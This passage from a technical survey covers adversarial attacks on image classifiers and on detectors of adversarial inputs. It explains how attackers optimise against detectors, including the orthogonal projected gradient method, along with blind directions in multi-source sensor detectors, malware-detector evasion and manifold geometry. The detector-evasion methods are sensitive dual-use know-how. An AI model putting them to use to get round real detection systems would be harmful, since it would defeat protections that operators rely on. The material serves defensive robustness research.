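A cap cannot give an attacker more options, because every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap. Where the success rate rose with the cap, the uncapped search must have missed adversarial examples. In a separate test on ResNet-50 with a cap of 64/255, the capped attack's success rate was 4 percentage points higher than the uncapped attack's after one run and 2 points higher after five.

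The attack must account for the cap while it searches. When Shirian and colleagues ran APGD-l1 on ResNet-18, it succeeded 92 per cent of the time if they enforced a cap of 16/255 at every step, but only 47 per cent if they ran it without a cap and clipped the finished perturbation. For another attack, FMN-l1, the figures were 92 and 4 per cent. Clipping at the end discards part of the perturbation, which the attack could have moved to other pixels if the cap had applied during the search.

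An attacker who controls every pixel of an ordinary model's input therefore gains little from concentrating the change. Spread-out perturbations may also be harder to see. On ResNet-50, the cap of 4/255 reduced LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference, by 68 per cent, although Shirian and colleagues caution that this does not show what people notice. Sparsity still matters when the attacker can change only a few coordinates. It may also help against models trained to resist small changes everywhere, such as XCiT-S12, where every cap reduced APGD-l1's success by more than 5 per cent.

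### Proving that k changes are not enough

When a sparse attack fails, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor. Croce and Hein report results for an MNIST network hardened against l-infinity attacks. When attacks could change up to 15 pixels, the network's accuracy was 96.0 per cent under SparseFool, 60.0 per cent under PGD₀ and zero under CornerSearch. Someone who tested it only with SparseFool would have concluded that it was almost immune to sparse attacks.

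Exact l0 verification aims to prove that no change to any k pixels alters the label. The verifier has to cover every set of k pixels, and a 784-pixel MNIST image has 306,936 sets of two and about 15.6 billion sets of four. Testing examples is not enough because the pixels in each set can take any combination of values. The verifier has to prove that the true class keeps the highest score for every combination.

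A proof for a larger set of pixels saves work. If no change to a certain twenty pixels can alter the label, neither can a change to any four of them, so one proof covers 4,845 sets of four. Covering all 15.6 billion sets of four still takes at least 3.2 million proofs. Some of these proofs will fail, because changing twenty pixels often alters the label, and the verifier then has to divide those sets into smaller ones. The work grows very quickly with k and the size of the image. For 98 pixels out of 50,176, the number of possible sets has more than 300 digits.

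## Optimising against the detector itself

Few detectors measure the distance to the true data manifold, and none of those described so far counts changed coordinates. Attackers who stay in the tangent space or change only a few coordinates are therefore guessing that such perturbations will get a low detection score. An attacker who has the detector can instead search directly for an input that fools the classifier and keeps the score below the threshold.

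This search is also a more demanding test of a detector than a tangent or sparse attack. Within a given size limit, the inputs that meet both conditions include every tangent or sparse example that would evade the detector, so if a complete search finds nothing, the restricted attacks must fail too. A detector that withstands a tangent attack may still miss other inputs. In practice no search is complete, so a detector can pass the test because the search was poor.

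### The joint objective

Let L(x′) be the classifier's loss on the altered input x′, s(x′) the detector's score, and ε the limit on the size of the perturbation. The usual approach is to

maximise L(x′) − λ·s(x′) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where λ sets how much evasion matters relative to misclassification. Some attacks have no fixed ε and penalise the length of the perturbation instead.

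Finlay, Calder and colleagues tested their own detector with an objective of this kind in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (2018). They expected gradient-based attacks to move images to places where the model's output changes steeply, so their detector flags an image if the gradient of the output exceeds a threshold. It flagged 6 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images. The table shows its results on images that each attack had altered until the classifier got them wrong.

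| Attack | Flagged (per cent) | Median l2 length |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 96 | 0.31 |
| Boundary attack, which uses only the model's decisions | 100 | 0.36 |
| Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack | 100 | 0.34 |
| The same l2 attack with a penalty for detection | 22 | 0.81 |

Finlay and colleagues penalised the gradient of the loss, which cut detection from 100 to 22 per cent but made the median perturbation 2.4 times as long. The detector measures the gradient of the model's output, so their attack optimised a stand-in for the detector's score. An attack that optimised the score directly might be detected even less often.

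### Ten detectors in 2017

A year earlier, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) had re-evaluated ten detectors from seven papers. An attacker with full knowledge of each detector evaded all ten. Five added no robustness, three added only a little, and the other two added a meaningful amount only on simple data sets.

Where the detector was a separate network, they merged the two conditions by treating "adversarial" as an additional class. If Zᵢ is the classifier's raw score for class i, and Z_D is the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the input, the additional class gets the score

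(Z_D + 1) · maxᵢ Zᵢ.

Suppose the highest ordinary class score is 7. If the detector's output is 0.5, the additional class scores 10.5 and wins, but if the output is −0.5, it scores 3.5 and loses. A standard targeted attack on the combined classifier therefore succeeds only if the target class outscores the other ordinary classes and the detector's output is negative.

The table gives the mean l2 length of the perturbations with and without the detector.

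| Detector | Data set | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Metzen and colleagues' subnetwork | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Feinman and colleagues' density estimate | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |

Only the density detector forced the attack to use much larger perturbations. At a perturbation length of 3.81, people begin to notice the change to the digit. The CIFAR-10 perturbations grew by 34 per cent but remained invisible.

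For one of the ten detectors, staying near the data manifold and targeting the detector itself can lead to the same attack. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial images put unusual weight on the later principal components, the directions in which natural images vary least. Carlini and Wagner evaded this detector by changing only the first k components, which is in effect a tangent attack with a single flat surface for the whole data set. They then traced the detector's success to the borders of MNIST images, where pixels are almost always zero in natural digits but slightly positive in adversarial ones. An attacker who knows this may be able to evade the detector by leaving the border pixels unchanged, without estimating a manifold.

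### When the two aims conflict

A joint attack can fail because its objective is badly chosen. Feinman and colleagues' other score measures how much the network's output varies when units are randomly switched off. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the additional-class method, and the detector still caught 60 per cent of the examples. The score depends on the network's output probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single weight worked throughout the search. They eventually evaded the detector with a different objective, but the first attempt alone would have made it look fairly robust.

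Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why the weight causes trouble. Without a detector, the only constraint is the size limit, which PGD can enforce by a simple projection. The detector adds a second constraint with a complicated shape, so attackers usually move it into the objective with a weight λ. The attacker doesn't know the right λ in advance, and it may change during the search. With a bad λ, the attacker can produce an image that scores far below the detector's threshold but that the classifier still labels correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste.

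Their remedy is to pursue one aim at a time. While the classifier does not yet give the wrong label the attacker wants, each step follows the classifier's gradient. Once it does, the steps reduce the detector's score. But a step that helps with one aim often sets back the other, so the attack can keep undoing its own progress. Bryniarski and colleagues therefore remove the conflicting part of each step. If a is the gradient of the classifier's loss and d is the gradient of the detector's score, the step follows

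a⊥ = a − (a·d / ‖d‖²) d.

This vector is at right angles to d, so a small step along it leaves the detector's score unchanged to first order. When the attack works on the score instead, a and d swap roles. (The paper's printed formula appears to have the projection the wrong way round, but its text describes this version.)

They tested the orthogonal attack on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. It reduced the accuracy of every protected classifier to zero, and the detectors did worse than random guessing. One of the four, the Honeypot defence, plants patterns in the classifier that attacks easily find, then flags inputs that produce similar internal activations. Its designers had reported a 2 per cent attack success rate. Under the same size limit, the orthogonal attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time when the detector's threshold allowed 5 per cent false alarms, and 93 per cent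 when it allowed 50 per cent. Without the projection, the success rates were 99.8 and 50.5 per cent. The projection therefore mattered mainly at the 50 per cent setting, which is too strict for practical use.

Some defenders have tried to make the conflict unavoidable. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu et al., 2019) combines two tests based on properties of natural images. A natural image usually keeps its label when random noise is added, but a gradient attack can change the label in a few steps. To pass the noise test, an attacker has to push the image far into the wrong class. Changing the label again then takes many steps, so the image fails the gradient test.

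At a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, the detector caught at least 49 per cent of adversarial ImageNet images from attackers who knew how it worked. Earlier detectors caught none in the same setting. But Yu and colleagues designed these attacks themselves. The number of steps has no useful gradient, so they optimised a smooth substitute, and a better attack could lower the detection rate.

### Level sets and the data manifold

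The inputs that receive the same score form a level set of the detector. The orthogonal step moves along this set to first order, as a tangent step moves along the data manifold. The level set is usually much larger than the manifold, because holding a single score fixed rules out only one of the 3,072 directions for a CIFAR-10 image. In practice, the attacker has even more room, because the score only has to stay below the threshold.

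In the earlier worked example, the data lie in the plane of the first two axes and the classifier's gradient is a = (0.3, 0.4, 1.2). If the detector's score rises with height above this plane, d = (0, 0, 1) and a⊥ = (0.3, 0.4, 0). Here a⊥ is the tangent projection, so both attackers take the same step.

Now suppose that the detector has learned a tilted plane and d = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then a·d = 1.2 and

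a⊥ = (0.3, 0.4, 1.2) − 1.2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, −0.32, 0.24),

which has length 0.5. A step of length 1 in this direction raises the loss by about 0.5, as the tangent step does. It leaves the detector's score unchanged, although it ends 0.48 away from the real data (0.24 ÷ 0.5). The tangent step of length 1 is (0.6, 0.8, 0). It stays in the plane of the real data but raises the detector's score by 0.48 (0.8 × 0.6), so this detector is more likely to flag the on-manifold example.

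The directions that leave the detector's output unchanged are the tangent directions of the data manifold only if the detector has learned the manifold correctly and measures deviations in every normal direction separately. An autoencoder measures them separately when its per-pixel differences between input and output are used as the detector's output. If either condition fails, an attacker can also move in some off-manifold directions without changing the detector's output.

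### Blind directions

*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, October 2026) applied this geometry to systems that combine several data sources. One model makes a prediction from all the sources, and a detector checks whether they are consistent with each other. The attacker controls only some of the sources.

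Let b be the list of the attacker's adjustments. To first order, the adjustments change the prediction by u·b, where u is its gradient, and change the detector's measurements by Jb, where J is a matrix of derivatives. A harmful blind direction is one in which Jb = 0 but u·b is not zero. Many directions are only nearly blind, so Chebolu and colleagues define a visibility margin,

Γ = the smallest ‖Jb‖ for which u·b = 1.

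Γ measures how much the attacker must disturb the detector for each unit of harm. If JᵀJ has an inverse and the detector's measurements are on a common scale, Γ = 1/√(uᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹u).

The same detector can protect one prediction well and another badly. Suppose it responds fully to a change in one source but only a hundredth as strongly to a change in another. A prediction that depends on the first source then has a margin of 1, while an equally sensitive prediction that depends on the second has a margin of 0.01.

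Chebolu and colleagues tested this on data from a hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels, predicting the condition of four components, including a pump and a cooler. The attacker could rescale and shift the readings of each channel they controlled. The detector used PCA to measure deviations in the eight directions in which the data vary least, so it was a simple test of distance from a flat surface. It raised false alarms on 3.2 per cent of clean data and caught 82.8 per cent of random corruptions of a single channel. Yet it had a harmful blind direction in 64.7 per cent of cases, where each case paired one prediction with one to four compromised channels. The detector had no blind directions when it measured deviations in all 85 directions.

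These are first-order results, so they also ran attacks with changes of realistic size on one or two channels. They counted an attack as harmful if it made a component look healthier than it was. Across five splits of the data, attacks that followed the prediction's gradient caused the most harm but set off the alarm at least 94.8 per cent of the time. Attacks along the direction least visible to the detector, chosen without regard to harm, were harmful in 5.1 to 7.3 per cent of cases, with a median alarm rate of 36.5 per cent. Attacks along the direction least visible per unit of harm were harmful in 11.9 to 16.9 per cent of cases, with a median alarm rate of 49.2 per cent. This last attack caused more harm without an alarm on four of the five splits, mainly when the changes were small.

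Two neural-network detectors had no exact blind directions, but their margins varied widely, from 0.0029 to 1,138 for one of them. Attacks tended to evade these detectors more often where the margin was low. The margin is less useful for predicting the amount of harm across operating conditions, where its rank correlation with harm on the hydraulic data was only −0.075. It was also little better for finding weak spots than the size of the prediction's gradient, which ignores the detector. With either measure, the first ten checks found a median of four real failures.

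The analysis can also help a defender choose which checks to add. On a data set of crop yields with five sources, a linear detector had harmful blind directions for six of the 31 possible sets of compromised sources. Adding a direct check on fertiliser reduced the six sets to two, and adding a further check on acreage reduced them to zero.

### Patches and malware

A detector may also make evasion harder even for an attacker who optimises against it. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) detects adversarial patches, such as printed squares that stop a camera system from recognising people. It marks the activations in an early layer of the network that exceed a threshold, and repeats this with 20 thresholds. A small second network then detects patches from how the clusters of marked activations change across thresholds. An attacker therefore cannot evade it by keeping activations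 below one known value.

The adaptive attacker minimised

(1 − γ) · (attack loss) + γ · (SpaNN's score),

where a higher γ gives more weight to evasion. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried seven values of γ from 0 to 0.95 and trained five patches for each. As the patches became better at evading SpaNN, their ability to hide people fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. Evasion thus cost the attack more than it cost the detector.

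They conclude that SpaNN is robust to adaptive attackers, but they tested only single patches on one data set of pedestrian photographs. Each patch also had to work on many images, which is harder than altering one image at a time. They used a fixed weight γ, which can cause perturbation waste, and did not try the orthogonal method, so a better search might find patches that fool both the model and SpaNN.

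*Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* found that defences against Android malware were much less resistant. Each app is represented as a list of yes-or-no features, and the attack minimises a smooth version of the number of changed features together with losses for the malware classifier and the detector of adversarial inputs. Against four defences with such detectors, including one based on density, the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with fewer than ten changed features, and always with 20. The most robust defence, PAD-SMA, had kept its accuracy above 83 per cent against 15 earlier attacks that could change any number of features. The new attack succeeded against it 36 per cent of the time with fewer than ten changes and 95 per cent of the time without a limit.

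Defenders can respond by training the detector on attacks aimed at it. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) sets this up as a game in which the attacker searches for images that evade the current detector and the defender updates the detector to catch them.

### Attackers who do not know the detector

The main reply in favour of geometric restrictions is that attackers often don't know the detector, and a tangent attack doesn't require that knowledge. A bank, for example, has no reason to publish its fraud checks and can change them at any time.

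This reply is strongest when the attacker doesn't know what kind of detector the defender uses. If they know the kind but not its parameters, they can train a substitute. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of Metzen and colleagues' detector on separate halves of MNIST. When they attacked one copy, 84 per cent of the examples also worked against the other, and making the perturbations 28 per cent longer raised this to 98 per cent. Against the density detector, an attacker with a separate 5 per cent of the training data did as well as one with full knowledge.

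Results on the hydraulic data were similar. With full knowledge, the attack shifted the predictions by a median of 0.155 on a standardised scale. The median shift was between 0.058 and 0.156 with substitutes of the same design, and 0.089 with a substitute of a different design. To first order, the attacks still barely disturbed the real detector.

Optimising against one detector can also help against others, so replacing a detector doesn't always force the attacker to start again. The patches that Byrd Victorica and colleagues optimised against SpaNN also evaded Jedi and Themis, and did so more often than their designers had reported for attacks aimed at those detectors.

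The reply matters little to a defender testing their own system, because they have the detector and can attack it directly. Tangent attacks are still a useful check on that test, because if they succeed more often than the joint attack under the same size limit, the joint search must have missed solutions.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Florian Tramèr, a computer security researcher, showed that detecting adversarial inputs and classifying them are closely related problems when the attacker can choose any perturbation up to a given size, even though detection only requires the defender to notice that something is wrong.

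A system that either labels an input or flags it is secure for an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or flags the input. One can turn such a system into a classifier that never flags anything. Given an input x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system does not flag, and returns the label the system gives it.

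Suppose the original system is secure at ε on an image x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. The search must find an unflagged input, because x itself is unflagged and lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, so it is at most ε from x. Since the original system is secure at this distance and did not flag the input, the label it gives this input must be correct. The new classifier therefore resists perturbations of size up to ε/2 on every such image.

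The argument also works in reverse. A defender with a classifier that resists perturbations of size ε/2 can flag any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. If an attacker moves x by up to ε, the midpoint between x and the new input is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly, so if it mislabels the new input, the defender will flag that input.

This gives a way to check ambitious claims. If a detector makes a system secure for 80 per cent of images at ε = 8/255, there must be a classifier that is correct on at least 80 per cent of images under any perturbation of size 4/255. If that accuracy is far above what the best known classifiers achieve, the detector's designers have either made a major advance or, more likely, tested it with weak attacks.

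However, the search may take far too long. Trying just three settings for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image would mean checking 3³⁰⁷² inputs, a number with more than 1,400 digits. The argument proves that a robust classifier exists, but not that it is fast enough to use. A fast, robust detector might therefore be possible even if no equally robust classifier is practical. The argument also doesn't apply to a detector that catches only attackers who are unaware of it, because such a detector does not secure the system against every perturbation within ε.

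## Do ordinary attacks leave the manifold, and what does it cost to forbid it?

Restricting an attacker to directions tangent to the data manifold weakens the attack more when more of the gradient is normal to the manifold. Researchers who think adversarial examples lie off the manifold expect most of the gradient to be normal to it, because ordinary training constrains how a classifier behaves on the data but not elsewhere.

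### Why the gradient might point off the manifold

The usual argument that ordinary attacks leave the manifold is based on the gradient of the loss. A well-trained classifier is confident and correct on nearly all real images, so its loss stays close to zero as an input moves along the manifold within one class. The loss can still rise steeply perpendicular to the manifold, where there are no training images. When it does, the gradient points almost straight off the manifold.

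*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*, by Li, Cheng and colleagues, shows that training loss and test accuracy don't determine a classifier's gradient. Adding a function that is zero everywhere on the manifold to the classifier's output leaves both unchanged, but can change the gradient's component normal to the manifold by any amount. For example, if the data lie in the plane of the first two axes, adding 5x₃ to the output doesn't change its value on the data, but adds 5 to the normal component of the gradient.

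However, a low loss does not by itself change the gradient's direction. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−q)), where q is the network's output, signed to be positive when the prediction is correct. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of q multiplied by −1/(1 + e^q). At q = 5 the multiplier is about −0.007, which shrinks the tangent and normal parts in the same proportion. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason for q itself to be steeper across the manifold than along it.

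### Codimension

A k-dimensional manifold in a space of n coordinates has n − k normal directions, and this number is called its codimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) that high codimension is a key reason adversarial examples are so common. Their attacker can start from any point on the manifold, not just a training image, and move it by up to ε. To resist this attacker, a classifier must be correct throughout an n-dimensional tube of radius ε around the k-dimensional manifold.

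Training images can cover the manifold and still cover very little of the tube around it. Suppose the manifold is a flat two-dimensional sheet, and the training images form a square grid just fine enough that every point of the sheet is within ε of an image. A classifier that is correct within ε of each training image is then correct on the whole sheet. But Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's upper bound on the share of the tube within ε of a training image is π/n, where n is the dimension of the image space, or 0.4 per cent when n is 784.

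This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional tube's volume lies close to its outer surface. With 782 normal directions, about 99.96 per cent of the volume is more than 0.99ε from the sheet. A point that far out is within ε of a training image only if it is almost directly above one, at most 0.14ε to the side.

The classifier can still be correct in the uncovered part of the tube. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image, does well there because moving straight off a flat sheet doesn't change which image on that sheet is closest. For two parallel k-dimensional sheets, one per class, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a method guaranteed correct only in balls around its training images needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many images as a nearest-neighbour classifier, a factor of 1,024 when k = 20. High codimension gives an attacker many directions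 off the manifold, but whether the classifier makes errors there depends on how it labels points away from the data.

### Weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that one simple kind of neural network extends badly. It has a single hidden layer of m ReLUs and computes

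N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ · x),

where the sign of N(x) is the predicted class. Each wᵢ starts as a list of n random weights with variance 1/n. Each uᵢ is fixed at either 1/√m or −1/√m, so gradient descent trains only the wᵢ. The training data lie in a linear subspace, which is a flat surface through the origin.

Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to wᵢ. These inputs all lie in the subspace, so the part of wᵢ normal to the subspace keeps its random initial value throughout training.

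The gradient of N at a data point is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the units that are active there, meaning that wᵢ · x is positive. If a units are active, the normal part of the gradient is a sum of a leftover random vectors, each with a squared length of about (n − k)/(mn). Since the vectors are independent, their squared lengths roughly add up to a(n − k)/(mn). Melamed and colleagues prove that the normal part has a length of at least

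√(a(n − k)/(2mn))

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−(n − k)/16). For 50-dimensional data in 784 dimensions, with half the units active, this lower bound is 0.48.

Units can switch on or off as the input moves, so a steep gradient doesn't guarantee a nearby error. A second theorem therefore constructs a perturbation by adding up the normal parts of all the wᵢ, with signs chosen to raise the units that favour the wrong class and lower the others. The same direction, or its opposite, works for every data point, and only the required length varies. This length is at most a constant times the network's output N(x) if a fixed fraction of the directions are normal and a fixed fraction of the units are active with the right sign. A typical input's length grows with √n, so the perturbation is comparatively small in high dimensions.

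The second theorem requires at least 32(m − 1) log(m²n) normal directions. With 734 normal directions out of 784, the network can have at most three hidden units. Melamed and colleagues regard the condition as a limitation of their proof technique, and their first theorem doesn't require it.

The leftover noise is also easy to reduce. Starting with smaller weights shrinks the normal part of the gradient in proportion. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, multiplies the untrained part of the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 8 per cent of that part remains after 50,000 steps. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network on MNIST images projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. Unrestricted attacks and attacks normal to the subspace needed larger perturbations, while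 attacks within the subspace needed about the same.

Image classifiers commonly use weight decay of roughly this strength and still fail under tiny perturbations, so leftover weights are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The proof also doesn't extend to curved manifolds, which Melamed and colleagues leave as an open problem. A circle, for example, has one dimension, but its points span a plane, so training also changes the weights in the direction normal to the circle. Real images are also not confined to a flat subspace. In MNIST, the first 153 principal components account for 95 per cent of the variance, and a network can learn from the small variation in the remaining directions.

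Li and colleagues think that networks do learn from it, and that this makes them fragile. They picture the data as a wavy sheet, with one class on the crests and the other in the troughs. A flat boundary halfway up separates the classes perfectly and is easy to learn, but it runs nearly parallel to the sheet, so a small push up or down changes the label. A robust boundary would have to cut through the sheet at right angles wherever a crest turns into a trough, so it would need many bends.

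Their measurements during training on CIFAR-10 fit this account. The share of the gradient in the main principal components was low before training, peaked after the first epoch (one pass through the training set), and then fell. Leftover random weights don't readily explain the fall, since they stay fixed or shrink.

### The price of a tangent step

How much larger a perturbation must be when it is restricted to the tangent space depends on the angle θ between the gradient g and that space, regardless of what causes the angle. Let the margin t be the true class's score minus the highest other score. Suppose the classifier is linear near the input, so a perturbation v reduces the margin by g · v. To reach the decision boundary, the attacker needs g · v = t.

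For a given length of v, g · v is largest when v points along g, where it equals ‖g‖‖v‖. The shortest free perturbation therefore has length t/‖g‖. If v must be tangent, g · v equals Pg · v, where Pg is the projected gradient, and the shortest perturbation has length t/‖Pg‖. Dividing the second length by the first gives

‖g‖ / ‖Pg‖ = 1/cos θ.

In the earlier example, g = (0.3, 0.4, 1.2), ‖g‖ = 1.3 and ‖Pg‖ = 0.5. With a margin of 0.65, the free attack needs a perturbation of length 0.5, and the tangent attack needs one of length 1.3, which is 2.6 times as long. An attack restricted to the normal direction needs a length of 0.65 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.54, which is 1/sin θ times the free distance, or only 8 per cent longer.

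A high ratio doesn't mean the classifier resists tangent attacks well. If the normal component of g doubled to 2.4, the free distance would fall to 0.27, which would raise the ratio to 4.9 even though the tangent attack would still need a distance of 1.3.

If the gradient points in a random direction, a perturbation confined to the k tangent dimensions of an n-dimensional input space must be about √(n/k) times as large as an unrestricted one to have the same effect. With 784 input dimensions, this factor is about 8.9 for 10 tangent dimensions and 4.0 for 50. A measured factor therefore shows that a classifier is disproportionately sensitive to normal directions only if the factor exceeds √(n/k).

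### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, claim that networks do favour directions normal to the manifold. They compare the decision boundary to a thin metal sheet that training hammers into shape. The boundary first moves close to the manifold, usually quickly, and then forms shallow dimples that pass just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. Shallow dimples are enough if the network's output changes steeply in the normal direction. This makes training easier but puts every image close to the boundary.

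In the earlier leaning-board picture, the boundary meets the floor along one line, and a cat image farther from that line is also farther from the board. A dimpled boundary stays close to the whole floor, so even the most typical cat image is a short vertical step from a wrong label. This would also explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise, since the attacker isn't moving the cat image towards real images of the other class.

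Shamir and colleagues first tested the model on synthetic data with known manifolds. They drew random codes of 128 numbers, divided them into two classes with a flat boundary, and mapped them to 3,072 coordinates. After training a network, they took one gradient step from each of 100 new points and divided the step's length by the length of its component tangent to the manifold. A random direction would give a ratio of about 4.9. The average was 32.8 when the mapping used trigonometric functions and 18.1 when it used polynomials, so on these curved manifolds the steps were much closer to perpendicular to the manifold than random directions would be.

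With a linear mapping, the ratio was 1.0001, so the normal part was about 1.4 per cent of the step. The theorem of Melamed and colleagues guarantees a normal part for data in a flat subspace, but it sets only a minimum length for that part. The two results can both hold if the tangent part grew much larger during training, or if weight decay removed most of the leftover noise.

For natural images, Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold with autoencoders whose codes had 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder covered only planes and cars, and the ImageNet autoencoder covered only goldfish and white sharks. The researchers estimated the tangent space at each image from small changes to its code.

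They then ran three versions of PGD with an l2 limit. One used the full gradient, one projected each gradient onto the tangent space, and one kept only the normal part. Each attack stopped when the label changed. The table gives the mean perturbation lengths, with those for the full-gradient attack calculated from the percentages that Shamir and colleagues report. It also compares the measured increase in length from staying in the tangent space with 1/cos θ for ordinary PGD perturbations and with the increase for a random direction.

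| Data set | Free | Normal only | Tangent only | Tangent ÷ free | 1/cos θ | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.15 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

Restricting attacks on these classifiers to the estimated manifold made the perturbations roughly four to six times as long, which is close to what the linear formula predicts. The formula also predicts that an attack confined to normal directions needs perturbations 2 to 4 per cent longer than the free attack, and the measured increases were 1 to 3 per cent. Ordinary attacks on these classifiers therefore leave the estimated manifold.

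The evidence that networks favour normal directions is weaker here than on the synthetic data. Only on CIFAR-10 did keeping the perturbation on the manifold increase its required size by more than it would for a random direction. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST behaves more like their linear example because even a linear classifier does well on it. They also note that the tangent part of an ordinary perturbation, applied alone, produced only 8, 4 and 2 per cent of the full perturbation's effect on the class scores for the three data sets. But this isn't separate evidence, because the linear formula already predicts a share of cos² θ, or about 7, 3 and 3 per cent, from the angle.

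Two details of the tangent attack may have affected the measured perturbation length. Its steps were ten times as long as those of the other attacks. On CIFAR-10, the stated settings give steps of length 1.2, so an attack that stops at the first misclassification could overshoot the decision boundary by a large part of the measured 1.87. The attack also used the tangent space at the starting image throughout and never returned the image to the manifold, so a long perturbation could have left the manifold if it is curved.

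The tangent attack also sometimes changed what the image showed. For example, it added a loop to a 7, and the result looked like a 9 to people as well as to the classifier. Such an image is not an adversarial example, because its true label has changed. If only images that kept their true label were counted, attacks restricted to tangent directions could prove harder than the table shows, and some images may have no tangent adversarial example.

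### After adversarial training

Adversarial training fits the network to adversarial examples with their original labels. Ordinary perturbations are mostly normal to the manifold, so these examples provide labelled points off the manifold, where the network previously had none. To fit them, the network has to reduce its slope in the normal directions. It still needs a slope in the tangent directions to separate the classes.

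Suppose adversarial training reduces the normal component in the worked example from 1.2 to 0.3 and leaves everything else unchanged. The gradient's length falls from 1.3 to 0.58, so the free attack needs a perturbation of length 1.11 instead of 0.5. The tangent attack still needs one of length 1.3, which is now only 17 per cent longer than the free attack's.

In the dimpled manifold model, adversarial training deepens the dimples, because the decision boundary has to pass beyond the adversarial example as well as the image. The shortest way out of a deep dimple runs partly sideways, towards images of the other class. Shamir and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that perturbations against robust networks partly resemble the target class.

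Li and colleagues measured how far the gradient turns by taking the main principal components of the whole data set as the tangent space and computing the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in it. This share is cos² θ, so one divided by its square root approximates how many times larger a perturbation must be to have the same effect when confined to the tangent space. The robust CIFAR-10 models were trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The ImageNet row covers four ordinary models and two adversarially trained ones, and its random value is for images of 224 by 224 pixels.

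| Data set and model | Components | Cost, ordinary training | Cost, adversarial training | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 300 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 300 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, several models | 400 | 6.9 to 9.5 | 2.6 | 19.4 |

Adversarial training reduced the cost to about a third on both data sets. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks again had a higher cost than a random direction. On ImageNet, even the ordinary models' gradients were much closer to the main components than a random vector would be. This may be because most directions in such a large space are very fine noise, to which classifiers respond weakly, so a random direction is an easy baseline to beat.

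TRADES made the tangent attack on DenseNet harder, even though it lowered the ratio of tangent to free perturbation length. The mean length of successful free perturbations rose from 0.090 to 0.664. Multiplying these lengths by the corresponding ratios gives a rough estimate of the tangent distance, which more than doubled, from about 0.45 to 1.03.

Li and colleagues also tried to turn the gradient towards the manifold without using adversarial examples. They projected the training images onto the first 300 principal components and added strong random noise along the next ten. With this method, 94 per cent of the gradient's squared length lay in the main components, compared with 42 per cent for TRADES. Yet the mean successful perturbation was only 0.308, less than half the TRADES figure. The method had almost eliminated short attacks that leave the manifold, but the network was still vulnerable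 to attacks along it.

### Training on the most tangential examples

Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. In Li and colleagues' tests on DenseNet, training with TRADES raised the error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images from 5.9 to 21.2 per cent. Yi and colleagues attribute part of this loss to adversarial examples with large normal components, which they think distort the decision boundary more than necessary. To reduce the loss, they propose a method of selecting examples called tangent direction guided adversarial training (TART).

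1. Before training, estimate the tangent space at every training image.
2. During training, attack every image in the current batch with PGD.
3. Project each perturbation onto the tangent space at its image and measure the length of the projection.
4. Train on the adversarial versions of the half with the longest projections, and on the clean versions of the rest.

Compared with standard adversarial training, TART raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5 to 83.5 per cent and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, from 35.9 to 36.6 per cent. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images, clean accuracy rose from 49.9 to 53.2 per cent and accuracy under AutoAttack was almost unchanged. Training took 1.24 times as long.

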